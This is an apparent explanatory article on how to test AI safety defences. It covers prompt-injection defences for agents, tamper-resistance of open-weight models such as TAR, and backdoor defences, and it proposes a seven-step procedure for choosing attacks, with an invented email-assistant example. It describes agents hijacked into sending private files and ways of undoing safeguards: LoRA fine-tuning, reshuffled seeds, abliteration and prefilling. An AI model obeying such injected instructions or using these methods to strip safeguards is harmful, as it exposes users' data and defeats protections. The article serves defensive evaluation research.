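| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions taken | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

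Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The difference is clearest for Meta SecAlign, because both of its figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for AI agents. The benchmark's stored attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the adaptive search 96%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human testers in 100%. The search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find, although the human figure combines all participants' results and doesn't show that one person does better than the search.

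These results prove that the defences can fail, but they are weaker evidence of how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing and picked the attack they expected to work best on each defence. They warn that the percentages are not comparable across defences, and they still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. The results also don't show whether a defence failed because its training omitted an attack or because it included only a weak version of a familiar one, since nobody retrained the defences with the new attacks included. For the three defences that train the model, Nasr and colleagues blame training on fixed or weak attacks, which also caused early image defences to fail.

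Research on image classifiers had already shown that a test described as adaptive can still be a poor one. Almost no image defences came with adaptive tests in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then got past all 13 defences they selected from three leading conferences, reducing most to the accuracy of a baseline model. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. The attacks that worked used only well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have beaten all 13. One of the 13 was Xiao and colleagues' network, which scrambles the gradients that most image attacks follow. This is why Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did so much better against it than PGD.

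The image defences failed despite adaptive testing, while many of the language-model defences had never been tested this way. A short program reliably outperforms people at attacking image models, but Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people still outperform programs at attacking language models. A language-model evaluation that uses only automated attacks therefore leaves out some of the strongest ones.

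### The leak in TAR's tests

Even a suite that contains the right attacks can unintentionally share something with the training. The outcome of a fine-tuning attack depends partly on the order in which the model sees the attacker's data. After releasing the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that a software library had been replacing their random seeds with its own default, so the test attacks used only data orders that the model had already trained against. After they fixed the error, TAR still held up for 500 steps across several orders, but its resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order.

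An outside team, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), had drawn attention to this variation in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the restricted biosecurity questions to about 45%. When the attacks were repeated, the best run of each raised accuracy above 60%, not far from the undefended model's 70.5%. RepNoise, another safeguard against fine-tuning, had originally been tested with the data in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the best of five runs sometimes removed nearly all the protection. The best run matters more than the average one because anyone with a copy of the weights can repeat an attack until it works.

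Qi and colleagues also changed the schedule that controls how much each attack step alters the weights, and the attack then succeeded far more consistently. They found that TAR's gradients were very large during the first few steps, which could ruin the attacker's model before it learned anything. They suspect that much of TAR's protection came from this early instability. If so, an attack that stays stable through those steps can avoid much of the defence, and an evaluation made up of attacks that become unstable will make the defence look strong.

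The suite that Qi and colleagues examined was an earlier one with 28 attacks. Twenty of them fine-tuned the model on the same data with different technical choices. Only two used LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and LoRA was the most effective. Suppose accuracy stayed at the guessing rate of 25% under the other 26 attacks and reached 70% under both LoRA attacks. The average would be

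$$\frac{26 \times 25 + 2 \times 70}{28} \approx 28.2\%$$

which looks like near-complete success, although an attacker could simply use LoRA.

The choice of test questions can also hide problems. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in their standard format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read the full answers. A corrected release removed this weakness, but it scored only 4.8% on school-level maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. That loss was far larger than the drop in general knowledge that the original paper had reported.

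### A procedure for choosing attacks

The following steps would catch most of these failures.

1. Declare the threat model before running any attack. A team that waits for the results can redraw the boundary around them. Qi and colleagues compare a good declaration to the rating on a safe, which may promise only that the safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. For an open-weight model, the declaration should say whether LoRA is one of the attacker's tools.

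2. Group the attacks by what they change and what access they need. Twenty variants of one method then count as one group and can't outvote a different method. Abad and colleagues likewise recommend testing attacks with different properties over testing many similar ones. For open-weight models, the groups should cover prompts, internal activity and weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, tested three such models, including one with a safeguard that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Harmful answers increased substantially when the attacker changed only the prompt or the internal activity, with no fine-tuning at all.

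3. Run the strongest affordable attack from each group. The strongest attack differs between models, so testers should try several candidates briefly on the defended model before spending most of the budget on one. In TamperBench, the testing framework that *TAMPERBENCH* presents, one fine-tuning attack did the most harm on 14 of 21 models but not on the other seven. A simple old attack also deserves a place. Abad and colleagues found that one backdoor defence let through BadNets, among the first backdoor attacks, 93.8% of the time.

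4. Keep one group hidden from the defenders. Someone outside the defence team should choose this group and reveal nothing about it until the model is final. The result gives some idea of how the defence will cope with attacks that nobody listed, and leave-one-out tests have shown how badly that can go. A single hidden group is a small sample, so it should differ clearly from the training attacks. It stops being a fair test as soon as the developers retrain in response to the results.

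5. Generate the attacks afresh against the final model. Stored attacks exploit the weaknesses of whichever model they came from. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives a striking example in CAISI's *Technical Blog* of January 2025. It tested AI agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest ready-made attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, while the best attack that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed for this model succeeded in 81%. They developed their attacks on one set of user tasks and measured them on another, so the attacks had not merely been fitted to the test tasks. Fresh attacks should also use new random seeds and, if possible, separately written code, which could have exposed the leak in TAR's tests.

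6. Allow adaptive and human attempts. The testers should know how the defence works, because a real attacker may find out. They should also be able to respond to what the model does. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The success rate was 0–1% on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds in which the attacker could see earlier replies. Some of that increase must come from having more tries. Pooling three attacker models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone, which is a good reason to use several attackers.

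7. Publish the budgets, the result of each attack and a list of what nobody tested. Budgets tell readers how hard the testers tried, and separate results stop an average from hiding a single bad failure. The harm done should be separate too. In CAISI's tests, five malicious tasks had an average success rate of 57%, but they ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. The list of untested attacks shows readers where the true union could be higher than the published one.

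### An invented example

Suppose a company has an assistant that reads customers' email and can send replies and files. The company trains it to ignore instructions in incoming mail, using three groups of attacks from a public collection, then tests it on 200 other cases from the same collection. At least one attack succeeds in 3% of these cases, and the company is ready to launch.

An outside team now follows the procedure. In the declared threat model, the attacker wants the assistant to send private files to a stranger. The attacker can email the customer and practise on their own account, but can't see the model's weights. They therefore can't use attacks that need the model's gradients, but they can use character strings optimised on a different model. The team also prepares a hidden group of attacks, in which the malicious request looks like routine office work.

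| Attack group | Access needed | In training? | Company's test | Fresh attacks on the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct orders in an email | Sending an email | Yes | 1% | 3% |
| Fake system notices | Sending an email | Yes | 2% | 8% |
| Orders inside attached documents | Sending a file | Yes | 1% | 2% |
| Optimised character strings | A substitute model | No | Not tested | 4% |
| Requests that look like routine work | Sending an email | No, hidden group | Not tested | 34% |
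| At least one | | | 3% | 41% |

The company's own test was accurate for the attacks it contained. The success rate of fake system notices rises from 2% to 8% because the stored versions were out of date, which the company can fix by regenerating them during training. The 34% rate for routine-looking requests is a different problem, because the company left them out of both training and testing. If these requests succeed 68% of the time against the assistant without its defence, training on the other groups has already halved their success rate. To find out how much further the rate would fall if they were included, the company would have to train a second version on them.

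The outside team also lets attackers adapt. On 50 of the cases, an automated search that can see the assistant's replies succeeds in 23, and ten human testers working for two days succeed in 41. The published report gives all these figures with their budgets, and says that nobody tested instructions inside images or attacks spread over several emails.

The company could now add routine-looking requests to the training mixture, but the outside team would then need a new hidden group of attacks. Meanwhile, the company could make the assistant ask the customer before it sends a file to a new address. This would limit the damage from any attack that gets through, including ones that nobody has tested.

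### Current practice

For weight tampering, TamperBench already follows much of this procedure. Hossain and colleagues used it to test 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. The limit matters because a search for harm alone can produce a model that complies with every request but is no longer capable enough to be much use to a criminal. Without the limit, one model's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

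They measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and published both the worst case and the average over malicious attacks. The worst case was above 0.74 for every model, including five with added defences. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended, but the model's general score before any attack was about 0.18 with TAR and 0.45 without it.

Another of their experiments shows what can happen when an attack is left out of both training and testing. They tuned two defences against a deliberately weak fine-tuning attack, then searched for the most effective weak and full-strength attacks on the defended models. On Qwen3-8B, the Booster defence cut the weak attack's harm from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, harm was at least 0.82 for every defence and model in the comparison. A developer who trained and tested with only the weak attack could have reported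 that Booster nearly solved the problem.

TamperBench's nine attacks leave out abliteration and prefilling, which Kuo and colleagues used successfully against tampering defences, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still be vulnerable to either. No human testers took part. The attacks are also public, which makes results easy to compare but means that none are hidden from developers. Hossain and colleagues designed the framework so that others can add attacks, which would help with the missing attacks but not with the lack of hidden ones.

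Government institutes have put more effort into human testing. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition to hijack agents that CAISI, UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several AI laboratories worked on together. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of those attacks succeeded.

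CAISI also found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. Testers with a small budget might therefore do best to develop attacks on the most robust model they can access, then try them on the others. They would still need to look for weaknesses specific to each model. In Jain and colleagues' tests, attacks had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4.

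*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which describes the 13-model competition, reports that each laboratory received the attacks on its own models, while UK AISI and CAISI received the full set. This should help the laboratories repair their models. But once a laboratory trains on those attacks, they can no longer serve as a hidden group for it, so the next evaluation needs new ones.

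Written guidance is less settled than the testing. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan based on five principles. The institute followed it with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The research organisation GovAI still finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them between companies. Its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations and puts comparability first. Nasr and colleagues recommend that laboratories keep using human testers and give them details of every defence in the system.

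### Cost and completeness

Testing a defence against many attacks can require a lot of computing time or many participants. TamperBench's main experiment needed 21 × 9 × 40 = 7,560 attack trials. Abad and colleagues used more than 170 days of computing time for 2,798 backdoor experiments, even after excluding two of their defences and the runs that timed out. Most university groups and small companies cannot run competitions with hundreds of participants.

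But testers don't need to run every attack. They can start with the attack in each group that takes the fewest resources and stop if one breaks the defence, because one clear success is enough to show that the defence needs more work. Only defences that survive this stage need testing with the more demanding attacks. Some of the most informative tests above also took few resources. Qi and colleagues exposed TAR's weakness by running three existing attacks five times each. Nasr and colleagues suggest that academic researchers spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and then make it easy for others to try.

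A developer without the resources for even this can make a narrower claim, such as "resists three known attacks at this budget", which is useful if it is true. The most resource-intensive tests are easiest to justify before an open-weight release, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

The other objection is that no suite of attacks can be complete, so passing one proves little. *Position Paper* (2024) points out that no single type of attack can currently represent all the changes an attacker might make to an input, and adding more types doesn't make the suite complete. Nasr and colleagues accept that testing can show that a defence is broken but never that it is robust.

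Omitted attacks can make a low score misleading, but they don't weaken the evidence from a high one. If at least one attack in the suite succeeds on 41% of cases, the true rate on those cases is at least 41%, whatever the testers left out. The value of a low score depends on how varied the attacks were and how hard the testers tried. A score of 3% after a month of adaptive attacks by people who knew the defence is much stronger evidence of robustness than 3% on a downloaded list of prompts.

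A fixed suite of attacks can do harm if developers start to train for it, because its scores will then improve faster than the defences do. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own attacks as a target. Changing the hidden group for each evaluation makes such training harder. *Position Paper* also argues for research on what it calls continual adaptive robustness, where a defence has to keep up with new attacks. For a hosted model, this means testing again whenever someone publishes a strong new attack, and rerunning the old attacks after every repair in case it has reopened an earlier gap.
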